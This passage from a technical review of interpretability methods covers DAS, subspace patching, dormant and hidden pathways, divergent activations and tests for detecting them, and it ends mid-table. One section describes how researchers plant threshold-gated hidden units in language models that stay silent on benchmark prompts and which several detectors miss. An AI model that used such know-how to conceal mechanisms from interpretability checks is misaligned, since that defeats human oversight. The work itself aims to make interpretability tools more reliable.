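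This geometric point is correct, but both sides rely on it. The argument that these subspaces are common depends on natural activations varying within the null space, because the misleading patch gets its difference between source and base from that variation. The geometry does not explain why the effect should disappear when a researcher patches only the row-space part or replaces the whole layer.

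Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay "by construction" on the data-induced submanifold, the set of activations that inputs can produce. This is true when a researcher replaces a whole layer, because the new activation comes from a real input, but it isn't true of subspace patches. Even the h₃ patch in the three-unit network produces an activation that no input can produce.

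"Latent causal structure" is a fair description of what DAS finds in the MLP, if it means what the layer would do when pushed into an unusual state. But the random layer has the same kind of latent structure, so the finding is mostly about matrices with large null spaces, and we learn little from it about what GPT-2 small learned. A reader could easily go on to infer from a DAS result that the model stores the order of the names in this MLP and uses it from there, and the word "illusion" fits that inference.

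### Two subspaces that cancel

Makelov and colleagues also seriously consider that the MLP layer might contain two real representations of the name order with opposite effects on the output. Replacing the whole layer would change both, and their effects would cancel, while patching only one would change the output. Whole components do oppose each other in this way. The name-order circuit includes "negative" heads that push the output away from the right answer, and other researchers have found heads that suppress copying.

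The two readings turn out to describe the same algebra. Take a disconnected direction d and a dormant direction m, perpendicular and of length 1, and form their sum and difference:

s₁ = (d + m)/√2

s₂ = (d − m)/√2

If source and base differ by D along d and agree along m, patching s₁ changes the layer's output by (D/2)W_out m, and patching s₂ changes it by −(D/2)W_out m. Patching both leaves the output unchanged. Every pair of a disconnected and a dormant direction can therefore also be described as a pair of cancelling directions, and no measurement of these patches can favour one description over the other. In GPT-2 small, patching the MLP direction lowers the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raises it by 8%. If the effects add up, patching everything in the layer except that direction should raise the preference by about 55% under either description.

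Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation the less likely explanation, partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. This argument is weak as it stands. W_out discards d, so the effects of s₁ and s₂ cancel automatically. The cancellation would be a coincidence only if training had produced the two features separately. The random layer is better evidence for their view, because it contains cancelling pairs without any training.

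The cancellation reading also implies that too many subspaces are real representations. The dormant direction m can be any row-space direction that doesn't vary with the order of the names, including one that would push the model towards the word "Paris". Combining it with the same null-space signal gives two cancelling subspaces that link the order of the names to "Paris". If s₁ and s₂ count as real representations merely because they cancel, then so do these two, along with a similar pair for almost anything else the layer can write.

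Real cancellation is still possible, and the row-space test can't rule it out. In the toy layer whose output matrix has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), suppose neuron 1 rises by 4 when a feature is present and neuron 3 falls by 4, so that source and base differ by (4, 0, −4). These changes contribute 4 and −4 to the first output, so they cancel. Patching neuron 1 alone changes that output by 4. The row-space part of neuron 1, rescaled, is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and the source and base have the same projection on it, so patching along it does nothing. The test would indicate a dormant pathway even though neuron 1 responds to the feature on every natural input and contributes to the output each time.

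This is unavoidable for any test based on the row space of a single layer, because if two signals cancel exactly in the output, their combined variation must lie in the null space. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need natural inputs that separate the two signals, such as prompts where neuron 1 responds and neuron 3 doesn't. In the name-order task, the MLP's output depended only weakly on the order of the names, but the prompts came from a narrow family. Makelov's tests on web text covered the residual direction, not the MLP direction.

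### What changed in the ICLR version

Geiger co-authored both the reply and the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov's paper. The longer 2023 version doesn't list him as an author, but Makelov and colleagues thank him there for help with the writing and for his "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

The ICLR version keeps the main experiments, the random-weights control and the word "illusion" in its title. Makelov and colleagues now offer an informal argument about how common the phenomenon is, and say that they "do not prove this". This version omits the four-token regression and the proof about linear separability, so the remaining evidence that features survive GELU is the experiments on recovering random directions. It also omits the discussion of what makes an explanation illusory and the section on cancelling subspaces. These cuts may only reflect the conference's page limit, since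 the paper refers readers to the longer text as its "full version".

Makelov and colleagues add a point that is close to the position of Wu and colleagues. They write, beside a diagram of the three-unit network in rotated coordinates, that if we patch arbitrary subspaces, we must treat the rotated network as "analytically identical" to the original. They showed the same kind of rotation in the earlier, longer version, but stressed that in a real model it would have to mix different components.

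This version also adds the suggestion that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. That fits the factual recall experiment, but it fits the name-order results less well. In those results, the direction worked on unseen names and sentences, and training on only two names didn't produce effective directions in every layer. So a small dataset can make a misleading direction look stronger, but using a larger one doesn't remove the direction.

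### Maps powerful enough to fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable by rotating the activations, which is a linear operation, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop DAS's linearity requirement. They allow any invertible function to transform the activations of each layer, then patch as in DAS.

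They prove that under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden activations, and that the hidden activations can be set to produce any possible output. Their formal definition also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on the inputs considered, so "any algorithm" means any way of computing that behaviour.

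A small example makes the result less mysterious. Suppose a network's hidden layer simply stores two bits, a and b, and its output is "true" only for (1, 1). A researcher proposes that the network first computes P, which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise, and then answers "true" if both P and a are 1. This algorithm always gives the right answer, but the hidden layer doesn't compute P. A nonlinear map can nevertheless relabel the four hidden states as follows:

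| Hidden state (a, b) | New coordinates (P, a) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | false |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | false |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | true |

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, copying P from the source changes the base's new coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The map turns these back into the hidden state (1, 1), and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The other pairs also work, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The map itself has computed whether the bits are equal. No rotation could do this, because no single direction gives one value to both equal pairs and another to both unequal pairs.

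Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in trained and untrained networks. When they repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with more flexible maps, they no longer saw the differences between layers that Geiger and colleagues had reported, such as the first layer being easier to align. With these maps, randomly initialised networks reached an accuracy above 80%. For the name task, they used Pythia language models, and their maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, with an algorithm for solving it.

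They call the choice of how complex a map to allow a dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps let them confirm any hypothesis, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between. One result suggests that the complexity of the map could itself be informative, since the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed.

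The theorem doesn't apply to DAS with its usual rotations, and Sutter and colleagues say that requiring linear maps avoids the problem. Dormant pathways show that linearity offers less protection than this might suggest. The search in the random MLP was linear and still succeeded, because the trained model around the MLP supplied the computation that would otherwise require a nonlinear map. With nonlinear maps and with dormant pathways, a high score depends on something other than what the searched layer has learned.

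### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They used networks small enough to list the possible explanations, and counted how many met the standards that researchers normally use.

Méloux and colleagues studied one network that had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, and on average each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from an algorithm, as DAS does, and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps with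 an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after about four gates.

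Some of this variety is less troubling than the totals make it look, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. The networks also had far more capacity than a single logic gate needs. But in a somewhat more realistic network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scales should explain why.

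Their second search assigned variables to groups of neurons and used no rotations, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on being free to choose arbitrary directions. This supports Wu and colleagues' point about multiple causal abstractions, that a perfect score doesn't single out one correct account of a network. The ambiguity also makes the score a poor basis for claims about where a model stores a variable.

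Méloux and colleagues interpret the reply as arguing partly that DAS explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling a model, and they consider the debate resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. This seems right for the three-unit network, because both descriptions of it predict the same outputs. But believing that the MLP layer in GPT-2 small passes on the order of the names leads to a wrong prediction about what happens when a researcher replaces the layer's whole activation, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to reject that belief.

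## Interventions that leave the range of natural activations

Makelov and colleagues found dormant pathways by looking at what an MLP layer discards. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider any intervention that puts a network into an internal state it doesn't reach by itself. They call such a state divergent and ask when divergence undermines the conclusions drawn from the intervention.

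Let S be the set of activations that natural inputs produce at some layer, and suppose an intervention is meant to make the network treat its input as class K. The resulting activation is divergent if it lies outside S. It is also divergent if it switches a ReLU unit on or off when that unit stays in one state for every natural input of class K. (ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with 0, so a unit is off when its input is negative.)

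A hidden pathway, their name for a dormant pathway, is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive for natural activations in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. This is broader than Makelov's definition because it depends on the context, so a unit that is active for many inputs can still be a hidden pathway if it is always inactive for the class the intervention targets.

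### Mixing the coordinates of two activations

Suppose the natural activations of a two-neuron layer fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first neuron gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is √2. Each neuron's value occurs naturally on its own, but no natural input produces both values at once.

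Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates from one natural activation into another always stays inside the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. If patching never left the set, we could build any combination by starting from one natural activation and copying in the other coordinates one at a time from other natural activations, so the set would have to contain every combination. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

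The axes here are the directions the researcher patches along, which in DAS are the rotated axes. Patching along even a genuine direction can move an activation outside the natural set, as the h₃ patch did in the three-unit network. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how far outside the set a patch moves the activation, so researchers have to measure both.

### Divergence in three common methods

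Grant and colleagues compared natural and intervened activations in the residual stream for three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs it, usually imperfectly. The third was Boundless DAS, applied to the price task that Wu and colleagues had used.

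| Method | Model | Activations compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers | 100 contexts, four token positions each |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 1,000 |

Their main measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD), roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to turn it into another. Natural samples also differ from each other, so they subtract a baseline:

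divergence = EMD(H, Ĥ) − EMD(H, H′)

Here H is a sample of natural activations, and Ĥ contains the intervened activations. H′ contains the natural activations that the interventions were meant to imitate. For a DAS patch, these come from inputs that actually have the combination of variable values the patch was meant to create.

All three methods moved activations away from the natural distribution, including mean-difference patching, which only adds one fixed vector. Grant and colleagues chart the sizes of these shifts but don't give the numbers. They also plot seven other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation and the estimated density of natural activations nearby. They warn that the EMD did not always match how divergent the activations looked in a scatter plot.

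These results show that divergence is common, but not that it matters, because EMD includes differences in every dimension of the activation, even those that don't affect later layers.

### Divergence that does no harm

The simplest harmless case is a change in the null space of the next layer, which leaves that layer's output the same however unnatural the activation becomes. Changing one negative number to another just before a ReLU is also harmless, because the ReLU turns both into 0.

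Divergence can also be harmless along directions that the network does use. Grant and colleagues describe a network with two variables, a and b, that rise and fall together, where later computation depends only on the sign of b. One input might give (a, b) = (1, 1) and another (5, 4). Patching b from the first input into the second gives (5, 1). No input produces this pair, but b is still positive, so the network behaves as before. They consider such a patch acceptable if it matters only which side of a decision boundary a variable is on, not its exact value.

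In the three-unit network, patching from 5 into 1 gave the harmless (1, 0, 5) along h₃ and (3, 2, 1) along the diagonal direction, which relies on the dormant unit. The diagonal patch is closer to the natural activations. The nearest natural activation to it is (2, 0, 2), at a distance of 2.45, while the nearest to (1, 0, 5) is (3, 0, 3), at 2.83. A researcher who rejected the more distant patch would therefore reject the genuine patch along h₃.

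### A mean-difference patch that switches on a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only later. Their main example is a network that takes in four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and computes three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

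The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations:

| Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The third unit is off in every row. The network recognizes class A through u₁ or u₂.

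The average class-A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B activation is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector that should turn B into A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class-B activations gives:

| Patched activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B, case 1: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which no natural input activates, while the two units that normally detect class A stay at 0. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would conclude that the vector captures how the network tells the classes apart. In case 2, the score comes from u₁, the unit that a natural class-A input activates, so the case 1 result doesn't apply to the patch in general, although Grant and colleagues describe it as though it did.

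They then check their diagnosis by moving the patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A activations. Unit u₃ switches off and the score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that an unnatural activation caused the effect. The check is less decisive than it looks, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, so case 2 also fails even though it used an ordinary unit. That point is the average of the two class-A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A. The convex hull of a class can therefore contain unnatural activations.

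A second example, in the paper's appendix, needs no silent unit. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and its sign determines the decision. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, with y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, with y = −1. Patching h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, the source's answer, although h₃ and h₄ have not changed. This is the same kind of cancellation that Makelov and colleagues considered for the MLP in GPT-2 small. Grant and colleagues think it unlikely in practical models, because two rows of a weight matrix would have to be multiples of each other, or the layer's input would have to vary in only a few dimensions.

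Even so, the example shows a gap in one of their suggested safeguards, checking which ReLU units an intervention switches on or off. The value 3 is within the natural range of h₂, so only the combination of values is unnatural. Checking each unit separately would therefore miss the problem.

### A change that appears only in another context

An intervention can also have a side effect that the test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the ReLU network with a fourth hidden value, c, which comes from the context and is unaffected by the patch. There are now three classes, and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter:

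- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

After the case 1 patch, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. Classes A and B each score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A, as intended, unless c exceeds 0.75, when it outputs C.

| Context value c | Natural class-A input, case 1 | Patched class-B input, case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | A |
| 1 | A | C |
| 1.3 | C | C |

Natural activations produce the answer C only when c is above 1.25. (The paper puts this threshold at 1, but its weights give 1.25.) The patch therefore changes the network's behaviour when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, and a researcher who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would see the intervention succeed completely.

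Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat interventions in varied contexts.

The example also makes it harder to classify a divergence as harmless, because one that has no effect on the prompts a researcher tries may still have an effect on others. In practice, it is hard to establish that every later part of the model ignores a direction.

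### "A" pathway or "the" pathway

According to Grant and colleagues, whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the slides for their talk, they contrast the claim to have found *a* computational pathway that does X with the claim to have found *the* computational pathway that does X. The diagonal patch in the three-unit network supports only the first claim, because the route through h₂ can carry the source's value to the output, but the network never uses that route on its own.

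Much of the disagreement between Makelov and Wu fits this distinction. Wu and colleagues make a claim of the first kind when they call a misleading subspace "latent causal structure", while Makelov and colleagues object to claims of the second kind.

Even a change in the null space can invalidate some claims. In the slides' example, a layer's weights have rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation leaves both outputs unchanged but changes every weight-activation product summed to produce them. A claim about the layer's total output would still hold, but a claim about what each neuron contributes might not. For a researcher who only wants to steer a model's behaviour, a dormant pathway may be good enough if it works reliably and has no side effects in other contexts.

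### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues also try to prevent divergence while DAS is training. They adapt a loss that Grant (2025) introduced in *Model Alignment Search* for comparing two networks by transferring activity between them. Grant originally designed the loss to help when researchers can't intervene on one of the two, as with a brain.

DAS normally rewards a patch only for producing the right answer. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss also compares the patched activation, ĥ, with a target activation, h_CL. The target is the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch was meant to create. If a patch is supposed to combine the base's value of one variable with the source's value of another, h_CL comes from inputs that naturally have both values. The loss is

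L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where the first term penalizes distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues add it to the usual objective with a weight ε:

L = L_DAS + εL_CL

They tried this with Boundless DAS on Alpaca. Because the prices in the task vary continuously, few prompts in the dataset had exactly the right values for a target, so they generated a suitable prompt for each patch. For small values of ε, the EMD fell while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. The loss therefore made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy, at least on this task.

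A second version compares only the parts of ĥ and h_CL that lie in the subspaces DAS assigns to the variables, and sums the losses across variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on synthetic activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of random noise. The meaningful dimensions formed a grid of ten classes, which a small network learned to distinguish. They then trained one alignment on answers alone and another on the CL loss alone, and tested both on classes held out of the alignment's training.

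| Training objective | EMD along the meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

Divergence fell by more than three quarters. Accuracy had little room to improve.

In a harder test, they trained separate networks on two groups of four classes, one more closely spaced than the other, and applied the alignment learned on each group to the other. The CL loss gave higher accuracy than training on answers. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the unfamiliar group, with IIA about 0.034 lower for every 0.1 increase in EMD. But the runs used three training objectives, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the objectives.

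The three-unit network has a known dormant pathway, which neither experiment had, and both versions of the loss are easy to compute for this network. With 5 as the source input and 1 as the base input, the target is the natural activation for 5, which is (5, 0, 5).

| Patched direction | Patched activation | Output | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 7.58 | −0.5 |
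| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.58 | −0.5 |
| Diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.62 | −0.5 |
| Natural variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first version works well here. It favours the direction along which natural activations vary and gives the diagonal direction the worst score. Distance to the nearest natural activation ranked the diagonal patch ahead of h₃, but the CL loss measures distance to the *right* natural activation, so the researcher has to know each input's variable values.

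The second version can't distinguish any of these directions. A patch copies the source's value along the patched direction into the base, and this value is natural because it comes from a natural activation. The patched activation diverges in how that value combines with the rest of the activation, which the second version doesn't measure when there is only one variable. It even gives the best possible score to h₁, which has no effect on the output. In the synthetic experiment, the irrelevant dimensions were random noise, so a source's value there was usually far from the average in h_CL, and the loss could rule them out. The problematic null-space directions in an MLP vary closely with the feature, so the loss would be much less able to rule them out.

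### Classifying a divergence

Grant and colleagues also propose a procedure for deciding whether a particular divergence is harmful, for claims where any change that leaves the output alone counts as harmless:

1. Take the patched activation and find its nearest neighbours among natural activations of the intended class.
2. Fit a flat surface through those neighbours with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most.
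3. Project the patched activation onto this surface. The difference between the patched activation and its projection is the divergence vector, v.
4. Add v to many natural activations and measure how much the network's output changes each time.
5. If the largest change is below a chosen tolerance, classify the divergence as harmless. Otherwise classify it as harmful.

In the ReLU network, the procedure classifies the case 1 patch as harmful. The projection is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so v = (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding v to the second class-A activation switches on u₃ and raises the score from 0.5 to 1.

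The diagonal patch in the three-unit network escapes detection, though. If the intended class is "x = 5", its only natural activation is (5, 0, 5), and

v = (3, 2, 1) − (5, 0, 5) = (−2, 2, −4)

Adding v to any activation changes the output by 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the procedure classifies the divergence as harmless. The vector contains both the extra contribution from the dormant unit and the missing contribution from h₃, and the two cancel. In a linear network this happens whenever the patched output equals the output for the intended class, as it does in a wrong-mechanism success. In a nonlinear network the two may not cancel exactly, so the procedure has some chance of detecting the pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) later tested the procedure on pathways they had planted in language models. Its scores for identifying wrong-mechanism successes ranged from 0.23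 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5.

Grant and colleagues present the procedure as an approximation and warn that it is especially unreliable for dormant behavioural changes. They say they have no principled way to classify pernicious divergence for an arbitrary claim, and that the CL loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. In their analysis, any divergence outside the null space could be pernicious. They are still optimistic that a large enough set of test interventions will be enough for many practical projects. That seems reasonable when the aim is to predict what an intervention will do in familiar contexts, but a larger test set can't reveal a dormant pathway that gives the expected answer every time.

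## Dormant pathways planted in four language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain which patches succeed through the wrong pathway, so nobody can measure how well a test finds them. Liu and Chen therefore added dormant pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Switching the added pathways off shows how much each intervention depends on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in all.

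### How to plant a pathway

The main experiments use two tasks, each with two possible answers:

- **Agreement:** "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is".
- **Gender:** "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" and not "she".

The source and base differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, or male or female. Liu and Chen kept the pairs that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1. They patched the residual stream at the subject in an early or middle layer, or at the last token in a later layer.

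Each planted unit sits two or four layers after the patch and reads the input to that layer's MLP at the last token. Let x̃ be this input after normalization, and let u be a direction of length 1. The unit's activation is

a = ReLU(u·x̃ − b)

where the threshold b is the largest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. For example, suppose the projections u·x̃ have a standard deviation of 1 and never exceed 3, and the margin is 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5. A patch that pushes the projection to 4.5 gives the unit an activation of 1, which changes the logit difference by about 3.

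Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions along which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Half of the 24 units are "confirmatory". Confirmatory units that read an ordinary direction push towards the answer that normally goes with it, and the other confirmatory units push towards one of the two answers, chosen at random. The units that aren't confirmatory push in random directions.

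Liu and Chen built four families of pathways, which differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Where the output goes | What is unusual when the pathway is on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight to the residual stream, from new units | Units that are otherwise always off |
| Hijack | Into one existing MLP neuron | One neuron outside its natural range |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Many neurons outside their natural ranges |
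| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

The first three families are "unit-visible", meaning a researcher could notice them by checking neurons one at a time. The in-range family is a harder version of the cancelling example from Grant and colleagues.

A planted unit is in a later layer than the patch and stays off until the push passes its threshold, whereas the pathway in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP began in the patched layer and responded to a push of any size. The row-space test doesn't apply directly to the planted pathways, because the patches are in the residual stream.

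### Two labels for a patch that used the pathway

After each intervention, Liu and Chen compared the logit difference when the pathways were on (LD) and when they were off (LD_off). They call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the winning answer's lead. They call it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the source's answer but would not have done so with the pathways off.

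Suppose the source's answer leads by 2 after a patch. If it still leads by 0.5 with the pathways off, the pathways supplied 1.5 of the 2. The patch is then pathway-dominated, but the answer doesn't depend on the pathways. If the base's answer instead leads by 1 with the pathways off, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success. Wrong-mechanism successes, in this strict sense, are only some of the pathway-dominated successes.

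Each configuration combined a model, a task, a patched site and a pathway family, and most had 1,500 interventions. These included full patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times normal strength, and several kinds of one-dimensional DAS. Liu and Chen took some of the DAS directions from the unmodified model and scaled these patches to up to four times their normal size. They trained others with the pathways already in place.

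Each test's score is its AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means the test tends to rank the genuine success higher.

### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

The simplest tests examine only the patched activation. One measures its distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, the local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface to 30 neighbouring natural activations and measures how far the patched activation is from that surface.

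On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family, so a researcher who trusted only the patches closest to natural activations would be more likely to keep a success that used the wrong mechanism than a genuine one. On the agreement task, the scores were just as poor for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the two Pythia models.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking intervention change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The three-unit network showed the same pattern, with the diagonal patch closer to natural activations than the genuine patch along h₃. Tanyel and Ayvaz add a geometric reason. An unscaled patch along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing the whole activation would, so it can switch on a hidden pathway without being unusually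 large. The reversal may also partly reflect the mix of interventions, many of which were deliberately strong.

The same distances were uninformative or misleading for successful patches, which are normally the only ones a researcher interprets. They look more useful when the comparison includes failed interventions, scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at picking out pathway-dominated interventions from the whole set. This is probably because stronger interventions are more likely to pass a threshold.

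Liu and Chen also planted pathways in a small network that sorts inputs into ten classes, where they could add harmless changes in the null space for comparison. When they set the distance tests to catch 90% of the harmful cases, the tests also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Grant and colleagues' procedure for classifying divergences flagged only 4% of the harmless cases, but it was much less consistent in the language models.

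### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the patch instead. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of the answer's lead depends on later neurons being outside their natural ranges:

1. Run the model on natural prompts with each answer. For every MLP neuron after the patched layer, record the range of its activations at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
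2. Apply the patch, and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Apply the patch again, but clamp each later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Work through the layers in order, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Measure how much of the answer's lead has disappeared, and divide by the typical lead on natural prompts.

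In symbols,

HPC = max(0, s(LD − LD_clamped)) / median|LD_natural|

where s is 1 or −1, depending on which answer won. If the typical natural lead is 4 and clamping turns a lead of 3 into a deficit of 1, HPC is 4/4 = 1. If clamping reduces the lead only from 3 to 2.8, HPC is 0.05. The test requires natural prompts and access to the model's activations, but no knowledge of where a pathway might be.

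In the ReLU network from Grant and colleagues, their mean-difference patch relied on a normally silent unit in one case and on an ordinary unit in the other. Clamping removes the entire score in the first case and changes nothing in the second. HPC therefore separates the two cases correctly, which the convex-hull check did not do.

Liu and Chen tried several versions. The standard version clamps every neuron, while a strict version clamps only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts. The local-projection version first moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface through 30 nearby natural activations, which can alter an unnatural combination of values even if each value is normal. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two tasks, for successful interventions only.

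| Test | Silent | Hijack | Distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.61 | 0.25–0.60 | 0.23–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC, rarely active neurons only | 0.82–1.00 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, all neurons | 0.83–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The standard version scored at least 0.82 on every unit-visible family in every model. The strict version failed on hijacked neurons because those neurons are often active on natural prompts, though less strongly.

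High scores on the silent family are not very informative, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because clamping a unit that is always 0 on natural prompts switches it off, which is almost how they define a wrong-mechanism success. Some scores on this family were as low as 0.83, which is more surprising. This is probably because HPC measures how far the lead falls, while the label depends on whether the answer changes. A patch whose lead falls from 8 to 2 gets a higher HPC than one whose lead falls from 1 to −1, but only the second is a wrong-mechanism success. Checking whether clamping changes the answer would match the label more closely.

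### Unnatural combinations of natural values

The in-range family is the more informative test, because HPC was not designed around it. The standard version did poorly on these pathways in most cases, and the local projection helped in some:

| Model | Gender, standard HPC | Gender, local projection | Agreement, standard HPC | Agreement, local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
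| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

None of the tests was reliably better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B on gender, but only 6 of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. The GPT-2 gender figures are based on just 71 such successes. Even so, a researcher with a new model and task could not know in advance whether the local projection would work, and Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

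### What DAS does when a shortcut is available

Liu and Chen then looked at DAS trained with the unit-visible pathways in place. The search could use the model's own mechanism, the planted pathways or both.

| Model | Gender: patches that succeeded | Gender: pathway-dominated share | Agreement: patches that succeeded | Agreement: pathway-dominated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
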